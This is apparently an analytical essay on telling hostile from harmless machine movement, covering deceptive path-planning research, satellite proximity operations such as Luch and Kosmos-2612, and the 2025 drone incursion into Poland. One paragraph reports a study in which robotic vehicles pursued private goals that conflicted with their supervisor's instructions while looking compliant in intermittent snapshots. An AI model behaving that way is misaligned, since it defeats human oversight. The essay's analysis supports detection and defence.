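Exaggeration also stops working at some point. With two targets, the program can keep raising its score by bending the path further, because the formula assumes that the observer considers only those two. Real people start to suspect a malfunction or some other goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped how far the path may depart from the expected one. In a second study, with 297 usable responses, legibility improved as they loosened the cap, then leveled off. They then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Viewers of the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than viewers of a moderately exaggerated one, and more inclined to think that the robot was going to neither target.

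The characters in the videos followed paths that the researchers had designed, so the results are about how people read motion and apply equally to piloted and preprogrammed machines. But the viewers had no reason to expect deception. In the table, the route that bends left begins as an honest, legible flight to the left-hand site would. An observer can't tell the two apart for the first 5 kilometres, and at that point assigns the left-hand site a probability of 88%. The honest drone adds 0.7 kilometres to its trip to make its destination clear, while the deceptive one adds 2.7 kilometres by the time it arrives.

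### What a deceptive route costs

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places while an assassin's controller watches. The convoy can show the false by making a wrong destination look more likely than the real one. It can also hide the real, which only requires that the real destination never look more likely than every other. Showing the false successfully sends the assassin to the wrong place, while only hiding the real forces the controller to guess, and the guess may be right.

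Every route eventually gives itself away, because the observer sees where it ends. Masters and Sardina call the last moment at which the real destination isn't the clear favorite the last deceptive point. They measure how late it comes by how close it is to the destination, since a convoy could circle a decoy for hours without getting any nearer to its goal. It can come no closer to the target than the radius described in the previous section, within which the true goal is always the most probable. In general, that radius is:

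radius = (target to decoy + start to target − start to decoy) / 2

If there are several decoys, the smallest result applies. The result depends on where the decoy is. Suppose an air base and a town are 40 kilometres apart, and a drone heading for the base enters 50 kilometres from it and 70 from the town. The drone's path can stay ambiguous until it is 10 kilometres from the base, about three minutes away at 200 kilometres an hour. If it entered 70 kilometres from the base and 50 from the town, the limit would be 30 kilometres, or nine minutes. Defenders therefore get the least warning when the target is on the way to somewhere harmless.

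To measure how much deception lengthens a route, Masters and Sardina generated 50 problems on maps from video games, each with one real destination and three decoys. The shortest routes had an average length of 215.9. Going to a decoy first and then to the real destination averaged 375.2, or 74% more. The shortest route that stayed deceptive up to the limit averaged 248.7, or 15% more. Their program found it by discarding every position where the real destination would have been rated the most likely. The route through a decoy was also less convincing to people. A person who sees a convoy reach a decoy and drive on knows at once that the decoy wasn't the destination, but a program using the standard formula still rates it the most likely for a while.

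Keeping a destination ambiguous takes little extra travel, partly because ordinary routes are often ambiguous too. A tenth of the way to the limit, 78% of the shortest routes still did not make the real destination look the most likely, and halfway to the limit 40% did not. If every deceptive route has this property, then observing it at the halfway point gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favor of deception. Just before the limit, where only 12% of the shortest routes were still ambiguous or misleading, the ratio is about 8. The observer can calculate these ratios only after the machine arrives, because outsiders do not know the real destination until then.

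A machine's range limits the deceptions it can attempt. Suppose the drone in the table can fly 11.2 kilometres, a tenth more than the direct route requires. It can fly up the middle, but if it veers 3 kilometres to the left, it can't reach the right-hand site. An observer who knows the drone's range can therefore rule out some feints before the drone turns. A sender with fuel to spare, or with many drones, has more options. Masters and Sardina describe a 2005 experiment by Root, De Mot and Feron in which reconnaissance drones flew over every road that could carry military traffic, not only the one their side planned to use, so the defender couldn't tell from watching them which road to guard.

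### Observers who expect deception

Masters and Sardina assumed a naive observer who doesn't expect deception, which they thought reasonable for a first encounter. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) model a suspicious observer. In their game, an attacker crosses a map toward one of two targets. For every unit of distance the attacker travels, the defender receives one unit of defensive resources and must immediately and permanently commit it to one target. Both sides know how likely each target is to be the real one, but only the attacker knows which it is. A detour uses fuel and also gives the defender time to build up defenses. The researchers contrast this with deception in computer networks, where sending a false signal can take almost no resources.

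They looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In that equilibrium, whenever the attacker gets closer to the more likely target than it has been before, the defender reinforces that target with a probability proportional to the new progress. Otherwise, the defender reinforces the other target. An attacker bound for the more likely target must eventually cover the whole starting distance to it, so on average it meets at least that many units of defense, whatever route it takes.

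The attacker chooses its route partly at random. In one example, the base rate was 60% for one target and 40% for the other. An attacker bound for the less likely target always took the same route, part of which could have led to either. An attacker bound for the likelier target left this shared route early a third of the time and stayed on it longer two-thirds of the time. If a defender saw the attacker stay on the shared route, both targets were therefore equally likely, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%.

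Against this attacker, the suspicious defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the real target, only slightly more than the 11 placed by a defender who trusted the standard formula. The difference was much larger for each target taken separately. When the more likely target was the real one, the suspicious defender had 15 units there and the trusting defender had 8.3. When the other target was real, the suspicious defender had 6 units there and the trusting defender had 15. On ground without obstacles, the two defenders did equally well. Against the suspicious defender, ambiguous routes worked better than heading for a decoy, and from some starting points the attacker's best choice was to go straight to its target.

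This result limits what an observer can gain from seeing the same rival many times. In equilibrium, the defender already knows how often the attacker uses each route, so a longer record of flights would not help it predict the next one. A record is useful for estimating the base rates and for detecting a rival that favors one feint instead of randomizing properly. Both kinds of attacker in the game are hostile, so an air force can't use the result to decide how suspicious to be of ordinary traffic.

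Observers also miss part of what a rival does. Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, studied a small uncrewed boat on a lake and a quadrotor in a laboratory. A supervisor had specified how each should behave but saw it only in occasional snapshots. Both vehicles chose their own moves and pursued a private objective that conflicted with their instructions. They achieved more of that objective when the gaps between snapshots could vary more widely, while their observed behavior stayed close to what the supervisor expected.

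A hundred harmless-looking sightings of the same rival machine are weak evidence of good intentions if the gaps between them are long, because a hostile machine could have produced the same sightings. The observer can at least check whether the time between sightings matches the machine's usual speed. Suppose radar loses a drone that cruises at 200 kilometres an hour and finds it 20 kilometres away 15 minutes later. A direct flight at that speed would have taken six minutes, so nine are unexplained. The drone might have flown more slowly, been delayed by wind or taken a detour.

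An observer that sees enough of a rival's journeys can learn how the rival hides its goals. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 consecutive encounters on maps with five possible goals and repeated the series 100 times. The observer was a neural network first trained on non-deceptive, shortest-path journeys. In each encounter, it saw the first 40 to 60% of the path and estimated the probability of each goal. It then updated itself using the full path and the real goal.

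A deceiver that always used the same method did well at first, because the observer had seen little deception. Over more encounters, the observer learned to recognize the deceiver's goal early in the journey. A program that adjusted its routes after every encounter and anticipated how the observer would learn stayed deceptive for much longer, though its paths were slightly longer. In another test, pirates chased the deceiver toward whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught every type of deceiver more often after 400 encounters than after 50, but the capture rate rose most slowly for the program that anticipated the observer's learning.

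Repeated observation is thus much more useful against a rival with fixed habits than against one that adapts. The experiment gave both sides feedback that they may not get in real encounters. The observer learned the true goal every time, whereas an air force may never find out why a drone came. The deceiver learned the observer's estimate every time, which a government would normally keep secret. But a government can reveal its estimate by its response, for instance by sending fighters to the wrong site. An observer that wants to keep the advantage of a long record should therefore avoid showing which destination it expects, as far as safety allows.

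### Restrictions that force an early disclosure

When Rostobaya and colleagues scattered obstacles at random over larger maps in the Bayesian game, deception became less effective on average, but its results varied more. Obstacles helped the attacker when they kept the routes to the two targets together and helped the defender when they split the routes early. A defender who controls the ground can therefore place obstacles where they split the routes.

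Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, asked how to change an environment so that any agent reveals its goal as early as possible. They measure an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear. They also give a method for calculating which actions to forbid to reduce this number. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) illustrate the problem with an airport, where a well-placed barrier can make people choose a direction sooner.

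In a simple example, a drone starts in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid, and its goal is either the top left or the top right corner. The example uses the assumptions in *Goal Recognition Design*, a tutorial by Keren and Yeoh (2019): agents take optimal paths, the outcome of every move is certain, the observer sees everything, and nobody moves diagonally. Each corner is six moves away, four up and two sideways, in any order. If the drone goes up first, it can make four moves before it has to turn and reveal its goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

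Suppose the observer forbids the first upward move from the starting square. The drone must then begin by going left or right, and no shortest path to one corner begins with a move toward the other. The worst-case distinctiveness falls from 4 to 0. Both corners are still six moves away, so an honest drone's route is no longer than before. If the observer instead forbids the last upward move in the middle column, the drone can still make three moves before turning, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls only to 3. A restriction works best at the point where the routes can first separate, because it forces the sender to choose there.

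The measure assumes that the drone wants the shortest path, but a deceiver may accept a longer one. After the restriction, a drone bound for the right-hand corner can still go left first and double back, which takes eight moves instead of six. Before the restriction, it could hide its goal for four moves without lengthening its path, but now any deception requires extra moves. The deception may also be more effective. After one move to the left, an observer using the standard formula with β = 1 gives the left-hand corner a probability of 88%, whereas without the restriction the drone could have moved up, which would have kept the odds even. Masters and Sardina make the same point, that redesigning an environment can help a deceiver by letting it point clearly at a false goal sooner.

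The observer can reduce this problem by making it harder to change direction later. Suppose the drone may cross the middle column only in the bottom row. If it goes one square left and three up before turning back, it has to come down again to cross, and the trip takes 14 moves. A drone with only enough fuel for ten can't make that trip. The equivalent in the air or at sea is a pair of separate corridors, but these depend on rules rather than walls, so a hostile sender can ignore them. Cutting across from one corridor to the other still gives the observer some evidence of intent, because a drone on a legitimate errand would rarely have a reason to do it.

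All of this depends on seeing the drone when it chooses a direction. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* extends the measure to environments where sensors miss some moves, by counting the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal. In the grid, suppose the observer has forbidden the first upward move but radar doesn't cover the bottom two rows. The drone can go two squares to the side and one up, and the observer learns its direction only when it appears in the third row. The worst-case distinctiveness is 3 again, almost as bad as with no restriction. The paper proposes reducing it by choosing where to put sensors. Here, one sensor covering the squares on either side of the start would return the measure to 0.

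## Satellites that approach other satellites

A proximity operation is a deliberate maneuver that brings one spacecraft close to another. An operator may want to photograph the other satellite, refuel it, tow it away as debris, listen to its radio links or disable it, for example by jamming or grabbing it. All of these require putting a spacecraft into almost the same orbit as the target, at almost the same point and speed, although an attacker who only wants a collision doesn't have to match the speed. The differences between these operations appear in the last few kilometres and often depend on equipment that outsiders can't see, and some equipment has both helpful and harmful uses, such as a robotic arm that can attach a fuel line or break an antenna.

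Johnson, Roberts and Weeden (2022), in *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit*, call an approach cooperative if the two operators agreed to it beforehand. When the servicing craft MEV-1 docked with the communications satellite Intelsat 901, the two companies had been planning it for more than a year. Such an agreement leaves little doubt about intent toward the satellite being serviced. Observers can infer much less from the lack of an agreement, because militaries don't announce intelligence missions, and a company removing unidentified debris has no known owner to ask.

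### Drifting along the geostationary belt

Geostationary satellites circle about 36,000 kilometres above the equator once a day, so each stays over the same spot on the ground. To approach one, an operator first matches the plane of its orbit. This usually takes little fuel, because most satellites in the belt already orbit in the plane of the equator. If the target is to the east, the operator then fires the engine to lower the orbit slightly, which shortens the time each orbit takes and makes the satellite drift east. Raising the orbit would make it drift west. At the target's longitude, a second burn reverses the first and ends the drift. The satellite then holds its position with the same small corrections that its neighbours make several times a month.

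The speed of the drift follows from Kepler's third law, which says that the time for one orbit is proportional to the orbit's radius raised to the power 1.5. Measured from the Earth's center, the belt has a radius of 42,164 kilometres. An orbit 10 kilometres lower has a radius 0.024% smaller, so each trip around the Earth takes 0.036% less time, or about 31 seconds. At 3.07 kilometres a second, the satellite gains roughly 94 kilometres a day on its neighbors, which is 0.13 degrees of longitude. A gap of one degree, about 736 kilometres, closes in about eight days. For small differences in height, there is a simple rule:

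drift per orbit ≈ 3π × difference in height

| Average height below the belt | Drift per day | Time to close one degree | Change in speed needed to start and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.13° | 7.8 days | 0.7 m/s |
| 35 km | 0.45° | 2.2 days | 2.6 m/s |
| 70 km | 0.90° | 1.1 days | 5.1 m/s |

The Russian satellite Luch, also known as Olymp, made a move like the one in the last row. On 17 October 2017 it left 32.7 degrees east and drifted eastward at about 0.9 degrees a day. Less than a week later it stopped at 38.0 degrees, near the French-Italian military communications satellite Athena-Fidus at 37.8. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the move required a speed change of about 5 metres a second. Luch stayed for over two months and came within 12.5 kilometres of Athena-Fidus on 27 November.

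During Luch's six-day drift, Athena-Fidus's operators could not tell which satellite to the east it was heading for. The burn that showed where it was stopping came only when it arrived. Even then its target was uncertain, because Pakistan's Paksat-1R was also stationed at 38.0 degrees, and Luch came within a few kilometres of it that same November.

Once a satellite has parked nearby, an attack could come with even less warning. At a closing speed of 1 metre a second, the satellite would cover 12.5 kilometres in about three and a half hours, so operators could have only that long to react, even after watching it for two months.

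### Less time in low orbit

The same rule applies closer to the Earth, where each orbit takes much less time. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth about 15 times a day. A height difference of 10 kilometres still produces a drift of 94 kilometres per orbit, but that adds up to about 1,400 kilometres a day. In October 2026 a Russian satellite closed in on an American-registered one from 200 miles to 3, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles*. With a height difference of 10 kilometres, a 200-mile gap closes in about five and a half hours.

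Matching the plane is much harder in low orbit, where satellites circle at many different tilts and in many directions. Changing a satellite's plane by one degree at 550 kilometres takes a velocity change of about 130 metres a second, roughly 25 times what Luch needed for its whole move. The plane change is therefore the best early warning in low orbit. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it a developing "trip wire" in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026). He argued that a broadband or imaging satellite would normally have no reason to share a plane with somebody else's satellite.

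A shared plane therefore suggests that an operator is interested in a particular satellite, but it doesn't show why. It also removes most of the delay before an approach. A satellite in the right plane but on the far side of the Earth from its target can reach it in about two weeks by flying 10 kilometres higher or lower, and sooner with a larger difference in height.

### Long stays and short visits

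Luch had occupied more than 20 positions along the belt by 2022, eight years after its launch. The operator Intelsat complained in October 2015, after Luch had come within about 10 kilometres of two of its satellites. According to The Space Review, an online space magazine, Intelsat also stressed that Luch had not tried to interfere with their services. In 2018 the French defense minister called the visit to Athena-Fidus espionage. On 31 October 2022 Luch came within 4 kilometres of another satellite, Intelsat 37e.

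Observers infer that Luch is eavesdropping more from how long it stays near other satellites than from how close it gets. RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026), a commentary from an American research organization, argues that an inspection satellite would pass by, take pictures and move on. Luch and a second satellite of its kind, launched in 2023, have often stayed with the same spacecraft for months. From a position between a satellite and its ground station, they can also pick up the signals passing between the two.

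The head of Germany's Space Command thinks the two Luch satellites have probably intercepted command links, the transmissions used to control a satellite. If so, Russia might later be able to imitate those commands and disrupt the satellites that receive them. Even if observers are right that the Luch satellites are intercepting signals, they still don't know what Russia intends to do with the recordings.

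The United States runs its own inspection satellites under the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP). They typically work in pairs, with one passing above the target and the other below. Samson and Brett (2025), in *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet*, count more than 20 close approaches, including some to Chinese and Russian satellites. Some of the approaches were to between 10 and 15 kilometres. The United States often approached Chinese satellites without coordinating first. Samson and Brett found no evidence that any of these American missions had damaged or disabled a satellite.

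Russian sources complained that some GSSAP approaches between 2016 and 2018 were hard to track and hard to distinguish from hostile maneuvers. The complaint may have been self-serving, but an observer who knew only the distances would have had little reason to trust GSSAP more than Luch. Unlike Americans, Russians can't ask the US government what GSSAP's orders are. A RAND review of two decades of Chinese and Russian sources found a sustained belief that American military activity in space reflects hostile intent, according to Payload, a space-industry news outlet.

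These accounts record where Luch and the GSSAP satellites went, but not which decisions the satellites made themselves. Moves along the belt take days, so controllers on the ground would have had time to order every burn.

### Refueling, rescue and practice

A maneuver that looks alarming can have an ordinary explanation. In July 2018 the Chinese satellite SJ-17 approached Chinasat 1C, another Chinese satellite that had drifted out of position, probably after a fault. Chinasat 1C later returned to its place and SJ-17 left for another satellite. Johnson and colleagues infer that SJ-17 was helping to diagnose the problem, although China never confirmed this. An observer who saw only the approach and didn't know about the apparent fault would have lacked the main evidence for this explanation.

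From about June 2025 to the end of the year, SJ-21 and SJ-25 repeatedly approached each other in the geostationary belt. They appear to have carried out the first refueling in that orbit. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an American organization that tracks activity in space, told CSIS that one burn had used about six years' worth of fuel. The burn would seem reckless for an ordinary satellite but makes more sense for one about to receive fuel or test a refueling system. China never explained what the two satellites were doing.

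In 2024 five Chinese satellites moved around one another in low orbit, and two of them may have come within metres of each other. An American general, quoted by the news site TechSpot, called it "dogfighting in space". Samson objects to the phrase because the satellites were orbiting, not chasing one another like aircraft, and because it implies a wartime purpose that nobody has established. When a crewed Chinese mission released a small inspection satellite, BX-1, in 2008, some observers similarly decided it was practice for an attack. According to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024), nobody has linked it to a weapons program.

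Flying this close makes onboard autonomy more likely, because ground stations see a satellite in low orbit for only part of each orbit. Kari Bingen, who runs CSIS's aerospace program, said that satellites in such formations maneuver autonomously, but did not describe the software. The American Orbital Express mission is better documented. In 2007 one of its two spacecraft, acting autonomously, transferred fluid to the other spacecraft and captured it with a robotic arm. In cooperative missions, the spacecraft often flies itself but waits at one or more hold points until a person on the ground allows it to continue. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a spacecraft has paused to wait for permission or as a programmed step.

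### The pursuit of ICEYE-X36

Russia launched a group of military satellites in April 2026, and in May four of them changed their orbital planes to match that of ICEYE-X36, a radar imaging satellite registered in the United States. Its owner, the Finnish company ICEYE, supplies images to Ukraine's armed forces. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* describes the maneuvers as fuel-intensive.

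In *Checkmate?*, published in June, the British defense institute RUSI considered three explanations: intimidation, interference with the satellite's signals, and physical destruction. It judged interference the most likely because intimidation alone seemed a poor reason to use so much fuel on four new satellites. The fuel use is strong evidence that the alignment was deliberate, but it doesn't rule out intimidation, since using that much fuel could make a threat more credible. RUSI thought destruction unlikely because no state had ever destroyed another state's satellite. That record supports a low but nonzero initial estimate of the probability.

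On 29 September one of the group, Kosmos-2612, raised its orbit. It moved more slowly at the higher altitude, so its position relative to ICEYE-X36 changed. It came most of the way back down on 11 October, and adjustments between 13 and 15 October aligned the two orbits. Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) reports the tracker Marco Langbroek's estimate that the satellites were between 26 and 470 metres apart at 1:35 a.m. GMT on 18 October. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) includes a photograph from the imaging company Vantor that shows them just over 1 kilometre apart, though this may not have been their closest approach. Kosmos-2612 then moved away.

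The first burn came 19 days before the closest approach and the last known adjustments about three days before, so the operators had some notice, but they did not know what Kosmos-2612 could do. Space Scout calls the satellite's design and purpose almost completely unknown, so its autonomy is unknown too. Russian controllers could have ordered the burns one at a time, or the satellite could have planned some of them itself. An observer would particularly want to know which was true for the final few hundred metres, because software steering by a faulty measurement could cause a collision that the controllers had not ordered.

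The withdrawal is evidence against an attack that night, but not against a rehearsal. Given that no malfunction had been reported, Space Scout thought Russia was probably demonstrating that it could deliver a weapon. An analyst quoted in Eckel's *Star Wars* saw "potential hostile intent" but thought that calmer observers regarded the approach as signaling. These readings are compatible, since a country can use the same flight to rehearse an attack and make a threat.

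### What each observation can separate

The table compares the evidence that an observer might have.

| Observation | What it helps to separate | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Matching plane in low orbit | Interest in one satellite from an unrelated mission | Inspection, jamming and attack can all require it |
| Distance | A deliberate visit from a chance pass, especially in low orbit | Geostationary neighbors are often close for innocent reasons |
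| Closing speed | A cautious approach from one that leaves the target no time to react | A slow visitor can speed up at the end |
| Duration | Inspection from eavesdropping | An attacker can wait as long as an eavesdropper |
| Lighting | An approach suited to photography from one that is hard to see | Lighting changes around the orbit, and radar doesn't need it |
| Radio emissions | Jamming, or open use of radar, from a silent approach | Eavesdropping needs no transmission |
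| Prior notice | An agreed approach from an uninvited one | Notices can be false, and most militaries give none |
| Past conduct | A habitual eavesdropper from a satellite that passes by | New satellites have no record, and missions can change |
| Release of an object at high speed | A possible weapon test from servicing | It comes late, perhaps too late for the target |

A long stay can help distinguish eavesdropping from inspection but barely change the probability that a satellite is preparing an attack. Suppose that of every 100 uninvited approaches, 60 are for inspection, 39 are for eavesdropping and 1 is to prepare an attack, and that the visitor stays for two months in 5% of inspections, 80% of eavesdropping missions and 50% of attack preparations. After a two-month stay, the probability of eavesdropping rises from 39% to about 90%, and the probability of inspection falls from 60%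 to about 9%. The probability of attack preparation rises only from 1% to about 1.4%.

A stated purpose can be partly true and still mislead. In August 2017 Russia described Kosmos-2521 as an inspector for one of its own satellites. Two months later Kosmos-2521 released another satellite, Kosmos-2523. The Secure World Foundation considers many recent Russian activities compatible with surveillance and inspection, but it finds the high-speed release of small satellites more suggestive of a weapons program, because there is little reason to release anything at high speed for an inspection.

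Several of these observations depend on tracking that can be poor. Through a telescope on the ground, two satellites approaching each other in the geostationary belt merge into one point of light, and they can be hard to distinguish while still several kilometres apart. In low orbit, trackers disagreed about a pass on 29 May 2026. Pultarova and Lorimore (2026) reported in *Russian Satellites Appear to Be Stalking a Spacecraft Aiding Ukraine* that an analyst at the company Integrity ISR put Kosmos-2614 within 13 kilometres of ICEYE-X36, while the tracking company COMSPOC estimated 43 kilometres. Langbroek's upper estimate for the October encounter was 18 times the lower one.

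Part of the problem is the standard format for public tracking data, which gives a satellite's orbit at one moment and doesn't allow for later maneuvers. Swope compared it to seeing an airplane take off and assuming it will fly straight for the next hour. The data also come mainly from the American government and American companies. Samson complained to CSIS that these companies gladly discuss Russian and Chinese satellites but not American ones. Anyone who estimates base rates from this record will overstate how unusual the Russian and Chinese behavior is.

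Software could sort through more tracking data than people can, but the data would still have these gaps. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space* (Hayden, Abel and colleagues, 2020) considers a satellite that has been trailing another and starts to close the distance. It warns that an AI system assessing the threat could escalate a conflict nobody wanted by misclassifying the behavior or leaving leaders less time to decide.

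### Judging the approach instead of the purpose

*Navigating Duality in Space* (McClintock, Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in June, recommends that governments assume every space system is dual-use and base rules on observable behavior and its effects. Intent, the user's identity and technical design could count only when someone can establish them definitively.

This assumption concerns capability, so observers can still assign different base rates to different satellites. A weather satellite that has held its position for ten years is still much less worrying than Kosmos-2612. The recommendation mainly removes the need to argue about whether a satellite is a servicing craft or a weapon, which outsiders can rarely settle.

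Two identical approaches may end differently, one with a photograph and the other with a collision. A rule based on behavior would treat both alike until the last moment, and waiting for the effect would leave no time for a warning. If an approaching satellite carries an unseen jammer, it may begin to do harm without changing its path.

The objection is right that a rule wouldn't help with prediction, but the rule could still be useful. It would let a government protest any unannounced approach within an agreed distance without first proving that the approaching satellite was hostile. The rule could also require the approaching satellite to behave in ways that limit the harm. Operators of cooperative missions usually choose a path that will miss the other satellite if communication fails. Extending this practice to uninvited satellites would make a collision course itself a violation, and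 an operator who only wanted to inspect could comply with little difficulty.

Under such a rule, the October encounter would be unacceptable whatever its purpose, because a satellite came within a few hundred metres of another without consent. But ICEYE would still have to estimate what might happen next to decide whether to use fuel to move out of the way, and "definitively established" is too high a standard for an operator with a few hours to decide. The RAND framework is therefore better suited to setting norms and judging incidents afterward than to choosing a defense during one.

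### Notices, distances and guards

Advance notice would help most with commercial servicing, where the operators have little to hide. The United Nations has already endorsed voluntary guidelines for states to share contact details and orbital data and to check for possible collisions. A notice could also include the target, the dates, the closest planned distance and what the approaching satellite will do if it loses contact. Observers could then compare the flight with the plan. Intelligence agencies would resist, because a target's operator, once warned, can change its transmissions or move it. A missing notice would remain weak evidence of an attack as long as these agencies also gave no notice of ordinary inspections.

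Johnson and colleagues propose starting instead with a record of how satellites usually move, against which observers could judge unusual movements. In a study that Bingen described at the CSIS event, Madeleine Chang found that 85% of Chinese geostationary satellites stayed put over ten years. Some of the others parked beside one satellite after another, and some kept drifting. Such a record could improve estimates of base rates, but common behavior isn't necessarily acceptable, since stalking would look normal if every major power stalked its rivals' satellites.

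Under proposals for keep-out zones, an uninvited satellite that came within a set distance of another could face scrutiny or defensive action. In the 1980s Albert Wohlstetter and Brian Chow suggested dividing the geostationary belt between the United States and the Soviet Union. Chow later proposed zones around individual satellites, since many countries now share the belt. Like the restricted corridors in goal recognition design, a zone lets observers infer more about a satellite's intentions when it crosses the boundary.

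The size of a warning zone around a satellite would have to vary with the orbit. Suppose the zone extends 50 kilometres along the satellite's path. In the geostationary belt, a visitor orbiting 10 kilometres higher or lower would drift 94 kilometres a day and need almost 13 hours to cross the zone. In low orbit, the same difference in height would carry it across in about 50 minutes. An interceptor closing at 10 kilometres a second would take five seconds. A zone wide enough to give useful warning in the geostationary belt would also include many ordinary neighbours. Athena-Fidus and Paksat-1R were stationed only about 150 kilometres apart, and France made no public complaint about Paksat-1R.

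Zones also have a weak legal basis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves each state in control of its own satellites but forbids claims of sovereignty over space, so a state can't legally bar others from approaching its satellites. Space Scout called the October approach a likely violation of international law. But Johnson and colleagues knew of no state that had made that claim about a close approach, and the United States, Russia and China had all made uncoordinated approaches. A declared zone could still help diplomats demand that another state's satellite leave.

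Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites* reports that Japan, France, India and Germany are planning or building satellites to guard their other satellites. A guard satellite could watch an approaching satellite at close range, avoiding some of the limits of ground tracking. It could also fly on a slightly tilted orbit, so that a satellite that came too close would risk a collision. It would probably do little against several incoming weapons at once.

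A rival would have trouble telling a guard from an attacker. Equipment for jamming or blinding a visitor would work just as well against a harmless satellite, and the guard's owner could change its orders at any time. A guard that closes in on an inspector also makes an uninvited approach. Sensors on the protected satellite would avoid this problem. Greg Gillinger, the Integrity ISR analyst, suggested them for satellites like ICEYE-X36, so that operators could see a visitor for themselves before deciding whether to move. The sensors would add weight and cost, and operators can't easily fit them to satellites already in orbit.

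## Drones that cross a border: attack, test or malfunction

A drone over a foreign country may have arrived by accident, especially near a war in which both sides jam navigation signals, whereas a satellite that parks beside another one has almost certainly gone where its operators sent it. During a large Russian air attack on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, and Polish and allied forces shot some of them down. Poland's government called this a deliberate attack, President Trump suggested that it might have been a mistake, and Russia said it had no targets in Poland.

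Several of the drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia sends alongside armed drones to overload Ukraine's air defenses. A Gerbera normally follows a route programmed before launch, and there is no sign that these selected their own destinations. The dispute was therefore about whether someone had programmed a route into Poland. With a drone that plans its own route, observers would also have to consider whether its software had routed it across the border without anyone intending it.

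### What Poland learned, and when

Tensions in the region were already high. On the morning of 9 September, NATO jets in Lithuania took off to look for an object that radar showed approaching from Belarus, and Vilnius airport stopped flights for half an hour. Charter 97's *In Lithuania, NATO Fighter Jets Were Deployed To Intercept An Object* gives the weather as one explanation for what radar showed.

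That night the drones entered Poland from both Ukrainian and Belarusian airspace, according to *Weaken, divide and deter*, a commentary from the Polish state think tank OSW. Between 2 and 3 a.m., fake social media accounts were already calling the incursion a "Ukrainian provocation". Around 7 a.m., the government sent alerts to three eastern provinces, asking people to report debris and keep away from it. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that day that Poland had recorded 19 airspace violations. Russia's defense ministry responded in the afternoon, and a wider public alert followed after 8 p.m.

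The count later rose. *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (2025), from the Polish state research institute PISM, reported 21 drones nine days after the event. In November, Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz put the number at 23, according to *Absolutely Real Threat*, a report from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media. Klisz said some had broken apart in the air, which may have confused the count of how many Poland shot down. The number of violations can also differ from the number of drones, since one drone can cross a border twice.

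One drone came down near Mniszków in central Poland, about 250 kilometres from the border. At 200 kilometres an hour, it would have spent an hour and a quarter over the country. Mniszków is nearly 800 kilometres from the nearest part of mainland Russia, while the Russian ministry said the drones in question could fly no more than 700. Mariusz Cielma, a Polish defense journalist, replied in Polskie Radio's *Experts debunk false claims about drones over Poland* (2025) that such drones can fly much farther without a warhead and with extra fuel. Analysts in Ukraine and elsewhere had documented drones with improvised fuel tanks, but Polskie Radio does not report that investigators found any in the Polish wrecks.

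Extra fuel would show that somebody had planned a long flight, but not where to. A drone flying from Russia to western Ukraine might also need it, particularly on a roundabout route that avoids air defenses. A SIM card for a Polish mobile network would be better evidence that Poland was the intended destination, because a drone meant to stay over Ukraine has little use for one. Some Russian reconnaissance drones communicate through mobile networks, but photographs and prosecutors' statements indicated that the drones in Poland carried no reconnaissance equipment.

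The same early evidence indicated that they carried no explosives. In November Klisz said that an investigation had found explosive charges in several of them, including supposed decoys. Observers had reason to expect this, because LRT's *Can NATO protect Lithuania's airspace from Russian drones?* (2025), published three weeks before the incursion, reported that a Gerbera carrying 2 kilograms of explosives had fallen on a Lithuanian training ground. The finding meant that the drones could have done more harm than first thought, but it was weak evidence of intent. An armed drone on its way to Ukraine would also carry explosives, and a government that only wanted to test Poland's defenses would have had a reason to leave them out.

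### Could jamming have sent them there?

According to Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors*, Gerbera drones probably rely on basic satellite navigation antennas that are easy to jam or spoof. Russia's more expensive Geran attack drones have antennas designed to resist jamming and spoofing. Gerberas had previously strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia, though never in such numbers.

Cielma argued that Ukrainian jamming could make a drone less accurate but could not by itself divert one by hundreds of kilometres. Many drones of this family also have inertial navigation, which estimates a drone's position from its own movements and needs no radio signal. The argument is weaker for spoofing, which can redirect a working drone, and it doesn't cover overshooting. A drone bound for western Ukraine is flying toward Poland, so it can cross the border without anything diverting it if it loses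 its position and holds its last heading. This would explain the drones that came straight from Ukraine better than those that came through Belarus.

*Poland says Russian drone attack was 'no mistake' after Trump comments* (Erling, Florkiewicz and Koper, 2025) quotes Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski as saying that 400 drones and 40 missiles entered Ukraine on the night that 19 drones entered Poland. Sikorski thought these numbers ruled out a mistake. But 19 out of about 420 drones is 4.5%, which could also be the rate at which the drones malfunctioned.

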